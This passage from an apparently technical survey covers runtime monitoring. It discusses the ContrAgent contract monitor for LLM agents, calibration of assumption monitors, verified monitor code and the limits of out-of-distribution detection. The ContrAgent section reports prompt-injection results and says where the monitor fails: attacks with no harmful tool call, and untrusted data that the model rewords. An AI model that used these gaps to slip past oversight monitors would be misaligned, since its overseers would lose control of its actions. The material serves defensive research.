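Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply the same method to LLM agents. Their system, ContrAgent, sits between the agent and its tools and records each action as one step of the trace. Its elementary statements come from a fixed vocabulary. Some concern structure, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument or result matches a text pattern, or whether the caller has a permission. Others compare a number, such as the size of a payment, the count of calls so far or the tokens used, with a limit.

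In ContrAgent's contracts, the environment consists of tool results, user inputs, permissions and other agents. An LLM can draft the formulas from a policy document, and people inspected the drafts before the experiments. The runtime checks don't use a language model, so the same trace always produces the same verdict.

In the paper's main example, the contract requires an approval, forbids the agent from issuing a refund before it, and limits each refund to $42. The contract makes no assumptions about the environment. Xiao and colleagues describe what happens when the agent proposes a $50 refund after approval. The other events below complete the session.

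| Event | Verdict on the guarantee | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Session opens | Currently false, as approval is missing | None |
| Agent proposes a $30 refund | Permanently false, as approval is missing | Block the call and remove it from the trace |
| Approval occurs | Currently true | Continue |
| Agent proposes a $50 refund | Permanently false, as $50 exceeds $42 | Block the call and remove it from the trace |
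| Agent proposes a $42 refund | Currently true | Let the call through |
| Session ends | True | Record the final result |

After a block, the agent receives a short explanation, such as "check the policy first", and can try again. Even a contract this small must be written carefully. A session in which no customer wants a refund fails the contract as stated, because no approval occurred. A version in the paper's appendix avoids this by adding "or the agent never issues a refund".

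Suppose the contract also assumes that the policy service returns valid authorisation data, and the service returns an empty result. The assumption has then permanently failed, so the agent satisfies the contract whatever it does, and a monitor that checked only for broken contracts would allow a refund of any size. ContrAgent instead keeps two verdicts. The environment verdict reports whether any contract's assumption has permanently failed, and the agent verdict reports whether the agent has broken any contract whose assumption has not permanently failed. ContrAgent blocks the event if either verdict reports a failure.

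This choice stops a failed assumption from excusing the agent without anyone noticing. It also lets a fault in the policy service halt an agent that has done nothing wrong. ContrAgent can withhold a bad tool result from the agent, but it can't undo what the tool did while producing it.

ContrAgent treats guarantees without a deadline separately. If the agent must eventually send a confirmation after each refund, no finite trace can show a violation, so the contract stays open. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unmet guarantees, and counts a confirmation that is still missing after that as a failure.

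### How well ContrAgent worked

Two of the three authors work for Sponsio Labs, a company that develops contract-enforcement software for LLM agents, and ContrAgent grew out of its open-source product. They tested it on four benchmarks, none of which separately measures how often the environment verdict is right, so the results mainly concern the agent's side of the contracts.

Only SOPBench tested live enforcement. It gives customer-service agents explicit procedures in seven domains, such as banking and healthcare, and includes tasks the procedures permit and tasks they forbid. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks per domain.

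| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second LLM checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second LLM was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked most legitimate work. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. The share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor can stop a bad call but can't make the agent more capable.

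AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The team replayed recorded runs and checked whether ContrAgent would have blocked the harmful call. With GPT-4o, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent still completed 71.8% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 72.6% without a safeguard. An LLM that removes unneeded tools reduced successful attacks further, to 6.84%, with the same 71.8% of tasks completed. ContrAgent was faster, taking 0.16 milliseconds per call compared with about 500 for the LLM. A second version of ContrAgent reduced successful attacks to 0.79%, but the team had derived its contracts from the same attacks on which they scored it, so this figure is weak evidence of how well it would stop new attacks. The first version also relied on the benchmark, using its task descriptions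 to establish which recipients were legitimate.

R-Judge is a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Its combined score of 91.8% was higher than GPT-4o's 74.4% and the human baseline of about 89%, but lower than that of AgentAuditor, which uses an LLM judge with a memory of earlier cases.

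The fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, scores customer-service agents by whether they leave the database in the right final state. Xiao and colleagues added 37 procedural rules. Claude 3.7 reached the right state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it broke a rule at least once on every one of those tasks. Nearly all of the drop to zero came from a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts with no violations rose to between 19% and 59%. A compliance score can therefore depend heavily on a single rule. The result doesn't test whether ContrAgent's verdicts are correct.

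### What the vocabulary leaves out

ContrAgent's predicates match patterns, compare fields and count. They can check that a tool's result contains a delivery date or that a message contains a phrase, but not whether the date is right or the message is misleading. For τ²-bench, the team had to omit rules that depend on facts in the environment's database. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed on AgentDojo, 82% involved no harmful tool call. In some of these, the agent put the attacker's text in its own reply. The check for untrusted data looks for matching values, so it can miss data that the model has reworded. All the predicates also depend on the surrounding software to report events faithfully.

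Gaps in the contracts can limit detection, as can the vocabulary. When the team replayed the SOPBench contracts on 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models, the contracts caught 75.1% of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. To test whether the monitor had misread events, the team supplied the correct value of the most influential predicate, but this raised the overall figure only to 75.4%. The team attributes the remaining misses to situations the contracts didn't cover.

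## What if an assumption can be checked only indirectly?

Even a contract that names the right condition is of limited use if the monitor cannot check that condition directly. The drone team could not measure what each photo covered, so its monitor checked height and tilt instead. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) examined this problem using a simple program that reads a file of GPS positions and adds up the distance travelled.

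### Two programs that read the same file

The contract assumes a certain file format. Each line holds one point: a timestamp, a latitude and a longitude, with spaces between them. The timestamp is a whole number that is never negative and never smaller than the one before. Latitudes run from −90 to 90 and longitudes from −180 to 180. This valid file describes a trip of about 2.2 kilometres due north:

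```
0 40.00 -75.00
60 40.01 -75.00
120 40.02 -75.00
```

Sokolsky and colleagues wrote two versions of the program, both correct for this format. The number-by-number version calls the input library three times, getting the next number each time, and treats the results as a point. The library skips both spaces and line breaks. The line-by-line version reads a whole line, takes the first three numbers and discards anything after them.

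The contract assumption describes the file, but the monitor runs inside the program and receives only the numbers that the library returns. It can therefore check only what Sokolsky and colleagues call the internal assumption, which is that the returned numbers are a timestamp, a latitude and a longitude in turn, each within its range, with the timestamps in order. Both versions have the same internal assumption, and it does not mention line breaks.

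Suppose someone upgrades the GPS sensor, and it now adds an altitude to each line:

```
0 40.00 -75.00 12
60 40.01 -75.00 14
120 40.02 -75.00 15
```

The line-by-line version discards the altitudes and still reports 2.2 kilometres. The number-by-number version reads the first point correctly, but then takes the altitude 12 as a timestamp, 60 as a latitude and 40.01 as a longitude. These coordinates give a valid point in Russia, north of Moscow, and the monitor accepts it. The program then reads −75 as the next timestamp, which is negative, so the alarm sounds. A longer trip would set off more alarms, which would suggest that the problem is systematic. The delay depends on the data. If the longitude had been +75, the monitor would have accepted the third point too, and the alarm would have sounded only at the fifth timestamp, when 15 follows 120.

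Now suppose the altitudes are gone again, but the file arrives without line breaks:

```
0 40.00 -75.00 60 40.01 -75.00 120 40.02 -75.00
```

The number-by-number version reads the same nine numbers as before and gives the right answer. The line-by-line version finds a single line, reads the first three numbers and discards the other six. It then reports a distance of zero, which is wrong, but the monitor raises no alarm because the one point that was read is valid. If the format also included the number of points, the monitor could detect that some were missing.

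Before deployment, Sokolsky and colleagues check that every file satisfying the contract assumption also satisfies the internal one. Any file that triggers an alarm therefore violates the format, but some files may violate it without triggering one. An engineer can find the violations that the monitor can't detect by computing the set of inputs that violate the contract assumption but satisfy the internal one. This set includes files without line breaks.

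It is harder to tell which deviations do harm, because that depends on the code as well as the input. Missing line breaks, for example, make no difference to one version of the program but break the other. A monitor inside the input library could check the format directly and catch both changes. But it would also raise an alarm in the two cases where the program still gives the right distance, and building it would require detailed knowledge of how the library works.

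### Conditions that nobody can observe

A programmer can open the GPS file and look for line breaks, but many assumptions concern quantities that nobody can look up. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the seabed and avoids obstacles. One assumption limits the error of its obstacle detector:

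|D_T − D_O| ≤ ε

Here D_T is the true distance to the obstacle, D_O is the distance the detector reports, and ε is the largest permitted error. The vehicle has only D_O, so it can't calculate the error, but a large error is more likely if successive reports vary erratically.

The accuracy of a dynamics model, which predicts how the vehicle responds to commands, is similarly hard to check. A monitor can compare the predicted turn with the measured one, but a mismatch might come from a strong current or a noisy heading sensor, and a match over a few seconds might be luck. Other agents' intentions are also hidden. A car that slows before a junction may be giving way or looking for a parking space, and for a while both produce the same measurements.

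In these cases a monitor can report a confidence, its estimate of the probability that the assumption holds given the measurements so far. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes a three-step method. Engineers first verify the system under explicit assumptions and write a logical formula stating which combinations of these assumptions are enough for safety. They then build a monitor for each assumption and adjust its confidences to match how often the assumption was observed to hold. Finally, they combine the confidences according to the formula.

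The formula matters because some assumptions are relevant only some of the time. In the pipeline example, "the detector has not missed an obstacle" matters only when the detector reports no obstacle, and "the detector has not reported a false obstacle" matters only when it reports one. Requiring both at all times would lower the combined confidence unnecessarily. The formula in the team's earlier position paper swaps these two assumptions, contradicting the explanation beside it. A monitor built from that formula would ignore the risk of a missed obstacle exactly when the detector reports a clear path.

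### When is a confidence right?

A monitor is calibrated if its confidences match frequencies, so that the assumption holds on 80% of the occasions when the monitor reports 0.8. Let M be the reported confidence and A the event that the assumption holds. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two:

ECE = E[ |Pr(A | M) − M| ]

The conservative calibration error (CCE), which Ruchkin and colleagues introduced, measures only overconfidence and takes the worst case over all confidence levels p:

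CCE = max over p of [ p − Pr(A | M = p) ]

Suppose a monitor reports 0.9 half the time and 0.6 the other half, and the assumption holds 80% of the time when it reports 0.9 and 70% of the time when it reports 0.6. Both gaps are 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. The CCE is also 0.10, because the reports of 0.9 are overconfident by that amount. If the assumption held 95% of the time when the monitor reported 0.9, the ECE would fall to 0.075 and the CCE to −0.05. A CCE of zero or less means that the monitor is not overconfident at any level.

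Calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. If an assumption holds 70% of the time, a monitor that always reports a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish times when the assumption holds from times when it doesn't.

To improve calibration, the team passes each monitor's output through a two-parameter curve, fitted to recordings where they know whether the assumption held. When fitting the curve, they can penalise overconfidence and underconfidence equally or penalise overconfidence more.

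### Combining three confidences

Suppose safety requires three assumptions to hold, and monitors report correct probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 that they do. If the assumptions fail independently, the probability that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684.

Unless the failures are known to be independent, the three numbers only narrow the probability that all three assumptions hold to between 0.65 and 0.80. In 100 runs, the assumptions fail 5, 10 and 20 times. If no two fail in the same run, 35 runs contain a failure and 65 do not. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the same 20 runs, and the other 80 have none.

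Murky water can blur a sonar image so badly that the detector misses obstacles, reports false ones and misjudges distances at the same time. When failures overlap because of a shared cause like this, the product is too low, which makes it a conservative estimate. The product is too high when failures tend to occur at different times, as when one camera fails in the dark and another fails in glare.

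Ruchkin and colleagues remark that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. The reverse is true when safety requires every assumption to hold, but the remark is correct for redundant parts, where one working sensor is enough. Two sensors with a confidence of 0.90 each have a combined confidence of 0.99 if they fail independently, but only 0.90 if the same mud always covers both.

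The team also tried other ways to combine confidences. A weighted average gives more weight to monitors whose output varies less. With equal weights, it would give 0.883 in this example, which is above the possible range for the probability. The "power product" raises the product to the power of the number of monitors, which gives 0.32, well below that range. Two further methods, logistic regression and a Bayesian estimate, have to be fitted to recordings of all the monitors together, so engineers can't develop the monitors entirely separately.

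### A car in a valley and a vehicle on the seabed

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the methods on two simulated systems, each with a neural-network controller and two assumptions. In each system, a region monitor estimated whether the vehicle's state was in the region where verification had succeeded, and a model monitor tested whether recent measurements fitted the motion model used in verification.

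The first system was the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must drive up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. A run counted as safe if the car reached the top within 110 steps. Verification had covered only the gentler of two hills, but each run used one of the two at random. The team recorded 2,002 runs with 196,449 measurements.

The other was an underwater vehicle that had to turn sharply to follow a pipeline. It counted as safe at a given moment if it stayed between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. Some runs started outside the verified region, and a fin got stuck in a third of the runs, on average. The team recorded 194 runs and used the measurements from the first 20 seconds of each, 3,880 in total.

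The table shows how well each method predicted safety with neutral calibration. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe moment a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUC | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: CCE | Underwater: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region monitor alone | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
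| Model monitor alone | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Power product | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Every combination distinguished safe from unsafe moments better than either monitor alone. Calibration improved less consistently. The product roughly halved the car's expected calibration error, but for the underwater vehicle it was hardly better than the region monitor alone. The Bayesian estimate had the best AUC on the underwater vehicle and the worst calibration on the car.

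Penalising overconfidence more heavily also had mixed effects. For the underwater vehicle, it lowered the product's CCE from 0.18 to −0.08 but raised its ECE from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, the CCE hardly changed, because the model monitor became more overconfident in its reports of 90% and above. The team suggests using confidences as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework that does this by reopening a goal in the system's written safety argument for review when the corresponding confidence falls below a threshold.

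### What the error bounds require

The team also proved that the combined confidence, used as a prediction of safety, has an ECE of at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. Here e₁ is an upper bound on the probability that the real system stays safe when its behaviour falls outside the model, and e₂ is an upper bound on the probability that the modelled system stays safe when the assumptions fail. e₃ is the ECE of the combined confidence as a prediction of whether the assumptions hold. If a system often stays safe despite failed assumptions, low confidence is weak evidence of danger. In the experiments, the car still reached the top in 18% of the cases with a failed assumption, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%.

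Overconfidence is easier to limit. If the assumptions guarantee safety when they hold, the combined confidence can't exceed the true probability of safety by more than it exceeds the true probability that the assumptions hold.

These results leave open how large e₃ is. For the product, the team proved a limit only for two assumptions, and only under several conditions. Once the combined confidence is known, the assumptions must be independent of each other. Each monitor's output must contain all the relevant information about its assumption, so that the combined confidence adds none. Knowing the combined confidence also must not increase the variance of either monitor's output. If the two monitors' largest calibration errors are a and b, the ECE of the product is then at most the larger of 4ab and

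√(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + a + b + ab

With errors of 0.05 each and variances of 0.04, the limit is about 0.14. The monitors in the experiments had much larger errors, which put the limit at 0.53 or more for the car and 0.86 or more for the underwater vehicle, even without the variance term. The product's measured ECE in predicting the assumptions was only 0.09 and 0.11. The theorem therefore does little to explain why the product worked well, and an engineer couldn't have relied on it to predict that result.

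### The monitor's own assumptions

A monitor that infers hidden conditions needs assumptions of its own. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that runtime verification traditionally assumes a monitor observes everything accurately, an assumption that a faulty sensor can violate. The monitors in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) use a model of the system to fill in missing information, so they can evaluate even properties that involve unobservable events. Like Bollig's model-based monitor, they are only as reliable as the model. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) describes a monitoring language in which engineers put such background knowledge into an assumption stream that "holds by definition".

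In a position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues criticise earlier safety monitors for relying on the same models that engineers are trying to validate. The criticism also applies to the mountain car. Its region monitor uses the equations of motion that the model monitor is testing to estimate where the car probably started. Those equations are wrong on the steeper hill, so the region monitor can be wrong too.

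Calibration also requires conditions in operation to resemble those in the recordings, which Li and colleagues call "no distribution shift". The experiments tuned the monitors on half of the data and tested them on the other half, so they don't show how well calibrated the confidences would be in unfamiliar conditions.

The monitor is also a program and can have bugs. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) presents a compiler that translates monitors written in Lola, a language related to Schirmer's RTLola, into Rust. The compiler adds annotations that let a separate tool prove that the monitor never crashes and always computes what its specification requires.

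One specification, for detecting a drone's phases of flight, failed this check because it estimated how often data arrived by dividing 1 by the time between readings. Two readings with the same timestamp could therefore make the monitor fail. Whoever wrote it had assumed, without saying so, that this would never happen. Finkbeiner and colleagues removed the division and tried again. Four attempts at the proof succeeded, two did not finish within three hours, and another four crashed or reported that some conditions might not hold. The proof therefore also depends on the reliability of other software.

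A program can also implement a mistaken specification perfectly. In *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues let engineers add assumptions about a monitor's inputs and assertions about its outputs, and a solver tries to prove that the assertions follow. They applied this to ten specifications based on interviews with engineers at the German Aerospace Center. The specifications had already passed tests on flight logs and simulations, and the people who wrote them considered them correct. The solver exposed errors in four of them and showed that a fifth could trigger two contingencies at once.

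One faulty specification was meant to warn of low fuel at 50%, 25% and 10%, but it computed the share of fuel used instead of the share remaining, so a full tank would set off all the warnings and a nearly empty one would set off none. The proof of the corrected version assumes that the fuel reading is always positive and falling. Baumeister and colleagues' monitor can check such assumptions during the flight, and it evaluates the assertions only when an assumption has failed. Compared with checking everything at every step, this cut running time by up to 64% when no assumption failed and increased it by up to 34% when all of them did.

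Even so, the check on the fuel assumption reads the same sensor as the fuel monitor, so it can miss an error in that sensor. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres at take-off and the sensor always reads 10 litres too high. Its readings are positive and keep falling, so the assumption appears to hold. The monitor treats 110 litres as a full tank and gives its 10% warning when the reading drops below 11. By then, the aircraft has less than one litre left.

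## Can out-of-distribution detection catch an assumption nobody wrote down?

All the monitors described so far check a condition that someone has stated. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead compares new inputs with the data used to train the model. When engineers collected that data, many conditions held that nobody listed, such as a clean lens or a dry road. If one of these conditions later fails, the next input may look different from the training data. A detector that picks up the difference could raise an alarm without anyone having named the condition.

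Suppose the rower photographs the boat before each crossing, and a program compares the photo with those taken before a thousand successful crossings. A cracked rowlock might stand out even if nobody had thought about rowlocks. A single assumption, that today's photo comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, would cover much of McCarthy's endless list. Whether this works depends on how the program measures difference and whether the failure is visible in the photo.

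### Three ways to score an input

Researchers usually call an OOD detector's test statistic a score. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined what the common scores actually measure. (This is a different team from the one that surveyed engineers' written assumptions.)

The simplest score uses the output of a classifier. A neural network that sorts pictures into airplanes, cats and trucks first turns each picture into a few hundred numbers, called features. From these it computes one value z for each class, and the softmax function converts the values into probabilities:

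p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and a low maximum triggers the alarm. If the values for airplane, cat and truck are 1, 5 and 0, the maximum is 0.98, and if they are 2, 2 and 0, it is 0.47. The score measures how sure the classifier is about which of its labels to assign. Because the three probabilities must add up to 1, the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these", so it can label a picture of a dog "cat" with very high confidence.

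A second kind of score uses the features directly. For each class c, the engineer computes the average feature vector μ_c, along with a matrix Σ that records how the features vary around the averages. The Mahalanobis distance of an input with features e(x) is then

min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

and a large distance triggers the alarm. Dividing by the variation matters. Suppose there are two unrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, and an input deviates from the average by 2 in one of them. If it deviates in the first, the distance is 4 / 4 = 1, but if it deviates in the second, it is 4 / 0.25 = 16. The score measures whether the features are far from those of the training pictures. However, the network learned those features in order to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, so they may leave out whatever makes a dog look different from a cat.

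The third score does without labels. A generative model estimates the density p(x), which is high where training inputs are common, and a low density triggers the alarm. This looks like the right quantity, but it measures how rare an input is in the training data, which is different from how likely it is to have come from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to

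p(x | OOD) / p(x)

The generative model supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The numerator is the distribution of inputs after the assumption fails, which nobody can specify for a failure they haven't thought of.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with training data that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model centred on 0 describes the training data perfectly, and it assigns a random OOD point a lower density than a random training point about 86% of the time. Moving the centre far to the left makes the model describe the training data poorly, but it then assigns lower densities to larger values, which raises the figure to about 92%. The best direction to move the centre depends on where the OOD data lie. If their mean were −2, the centre would have to move to the right.

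Density also depends on how finely the model divides the world. Suppose half of the training pictures show dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half show cats of 10 breeds. A model that captures the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog as 100 times rarer than a typical cat, although neither is OOD for someone who wants to detect other animals. That person would have to tell the model to ignore breeds, which requires already having some idea of which differences matter.

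### What the classifier never learned

To test feature-based detection, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and detection by Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the mountain car experiment) of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 of random guessing. Fur is enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network could classify its training images without learning the finer features that separate cats from dogs.

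The result with the dogs could be a quirk of a small network, so the team also examined larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wanted to know how much error is unavoidable for any detector that relies on a network's features. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ordinary pictures from OOD ones using their features and labels showing which is which. Real detectors don't have these labels. The team counts any error the oracle still makes on new pictures as irreducible. On the harder OOD sets, the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups, although a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.

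A second part of the error arises because uninformative features obscure the informative ones. The team used the OOD pictures to choose how many of the main directions of variation to keep, and computed the Mahalanobis distance from those alone. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects outside the 1,000 classes, made the detector worse at recognising pictures of textures and nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection. An engineer guarding against an unknown failure has no OOD pictures to guide this choice, and using the wrong ones can make detection worse.

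Softmax scores fared no better. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on the three OOD sets, with the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary pictures. On average, the scores caught only 33.5% of the OOD pictures. They could not separate pictures of striped textures from ordinary ones, because the networks were just as confident about both. Some ordinary pictures were also wrongly flagged. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network is unsure. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

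### Do the usual remedies help?

One remedy is to combine scores. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis and softmax scores, which helped with textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets. Where dogs and cats have the same features, the combined score can't distinguish them, because both scores are computed from those features.

Another approach is to measure the model's uncertainty about its own parameters, for example by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as training data grows, whether or not strange inputs exist. In the team's test, detection got worse as they added more ordinary data.

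Two further remedies use examples of outliers during training. In outlier exposure, the network learns to be unsure about a collection of unrelated pictures. This improved detection on most benchmarks but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures, which the network should have been able to handle. The other remedy adds a class for "anything else". The team trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

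Larger models trained on more data did better, though progress was slow. Even the largest, pretrained on internet-scale data, had an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Some of the improvement may also come from having already seen the test images in pretraining. Detection rose sharply for models whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures.

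Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the aim is to detect a change or to cope with it. A hospital that buys a new scanner usually wants its model to keep working, and designers build networks to ignore such changes, which removes the signal a detector would need. For detection, Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes, adding an extra class only where engineers can collect representative outliers, and developing new methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The last recommendation is hard to follow for unwritten assumptions because the numerator needed for that estimate is still missing.

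Their title is somewhat stronger than their evidence, because their experiments concentrate on difficult cases and they acknowledge that existing detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. An OOD detector may well catch a broken assumption that nobody wrote down, but success against one kind of outlier is poor evidence that it will catch another kind.

### Unusual or harmful?

Even a perfect OOD detector could miss ordinary-looking inputs that the model gets wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. Inputs outside this set are out-of-model-scope. The paper argues that engineers want to catch these inputs and that OOD detection is only a substitute for doing so.

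A network can classify an out-of-distribution (OOD) input correctly, and it can also make mistakes on in-distribution inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test pictures in three steps, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, a detector that rejected every brightened picture would have discarded about four correct answers for each error it prevented. The network also made mistakes on unaltered pictures, which an OOD detector is supposed to accept.

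The team measured the gap by simulating a perfect OOD detector with labels recording where each picture came from. They paired each of three image collections with nine OOD sets, which included new classes, altered pictures and deliberate attacks, and tested two networks on every pair. When the OOD pictures showed new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments. It missed more when the pictures were altered or attacked, and it also rejected many correct answers.

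These were small image classifiers, and the percentages depend heavily on how many strange pictures the test contains. Suppose a network makes 70 mistakes on 1,000 ordinary pictures and is wrong on every picture of a new class. If the test includes 1,000 pictures of the new class, a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of 1,070 errors, or 93%. If it includes only 10, the detector catches 10 of 80, or about 13%. Strange inputs are rare in ordinary operation, so most errors may well occur on inputs that look normal.

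When the goal is to detect failed assumptions, an alarm can be right even if the network's answer is correct. If the engineers assumed that the lighting would stay the same, a detector that flags a brightened picture of a cat has found a real violation, even if the network still recognises the cat. But an agent that stops at every such alarm will get very little done.

### Setting a threshold for an unknown threat

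A detector also needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't show where to set it. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of choosing one for each detector: tuning on ordinary pictures alone, on ordinary pictures plus the threat it would later face, on ordinary pictures plus eight other threats, or on all of these together. Pairing 24 detectors with nine threats gave 216 cases for each method.

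Their first criterion for a good threshold was the F1 score, which balances the share of errors caught against the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 runs, it led to a threshold that rejected every picture. They therefore balanced the rare and common cases in the tuning data, and also tried another criterion:

√(share of errors caught × share of correct answers accepted)

A detector that rejects everything accepts no correct answers, so it scores zero.

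Detectors did best when the tuning data included the threat they would later face. Tuning on other threats instead helped under one criterion and hurt under a second. When the tuning data already contained eight other threats, adding the one the detector would face made no detectable difference. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the threats, which spreads the scores so widely that the best threshold for the mixture suits no single threat. They recommend that an engineer who doesn't know which threats to expect tune on ordinary pictures alone, using the second criterion. Their tests compare rankings, so they show which method tends to do better but not by how much.

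### Landing an aircraft by camera

More recent work on aircraft combines several kinds of monitor. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on a network that locates the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the approach cone specified in the written operating conditions. The second, an OOD monitor, computes each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejects values that were extreme in the training data. The third, an out-of-model-scope monitor, checks whether the network's internal features fall within ranges recorded during correct detections.

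On 2,212 synthetic test pictures, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time. The figures below follow from the team's results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| OOD | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| All three | 48.0% | 40.8% |

If a monitor rejected pictures at random, the share of errors it caught would equal the share of pictures it rejected. The first two monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors, while the out-of-model-scope monitor was almost twice as good. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors catch different errors and so complement each other, but they consider the number of rejected pictures too high for safety-critical use. About three quarters of the combined system's rejections discarded a correct answer.

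The monitors ranked differently when the team corrupted the pictures. Under the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of them. The OOD monitor rejected every picture, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of the errors, perhaps because the noise also disrupted the features it relies on. But under medium frosted blur, the OOD monitor caught only about 16% of the errors. Someone had to choose the four image properties it uses, which meant guessing how future failures would look.

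In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates the positions of the four runway corners. They broke its internal representation down into 512 recurring patterns, called atoms, and classified an atom as "contentful" if it appeared about equally often in pictures from two simulators and two satellite services. Atoms that responded to runway edges or threshold markings tended to qualify, while those that responded to the colours of a particular source did not. The monitor checks whether enough contentful atoms are present to trust the estimate.

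Using only 34 atoms, the monitor distinguished pictures with a runway from pictures cropped to exclude all four runway corners, with an AUROC of 0.96. This is a good result, but the task was easy. The team had trained the monitor on examples of both kinds, so it didn't have to detect an unfamiliar kind of failure. A missing runway is also much cruder than the errors that matter in landing, where being off by more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. Valentin and colleagues call their method out-of-model-scope detection, but it checks whether relevant features are present, whereas Guérin uses the term for detecting wrong answers.

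The team points out that the method also makes a background assumption, which is that whatever the four sources share is relevant to the task. If all four show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies will count as contentful, even though it has nothing to do with the runway.

### Asking a language model what is odd

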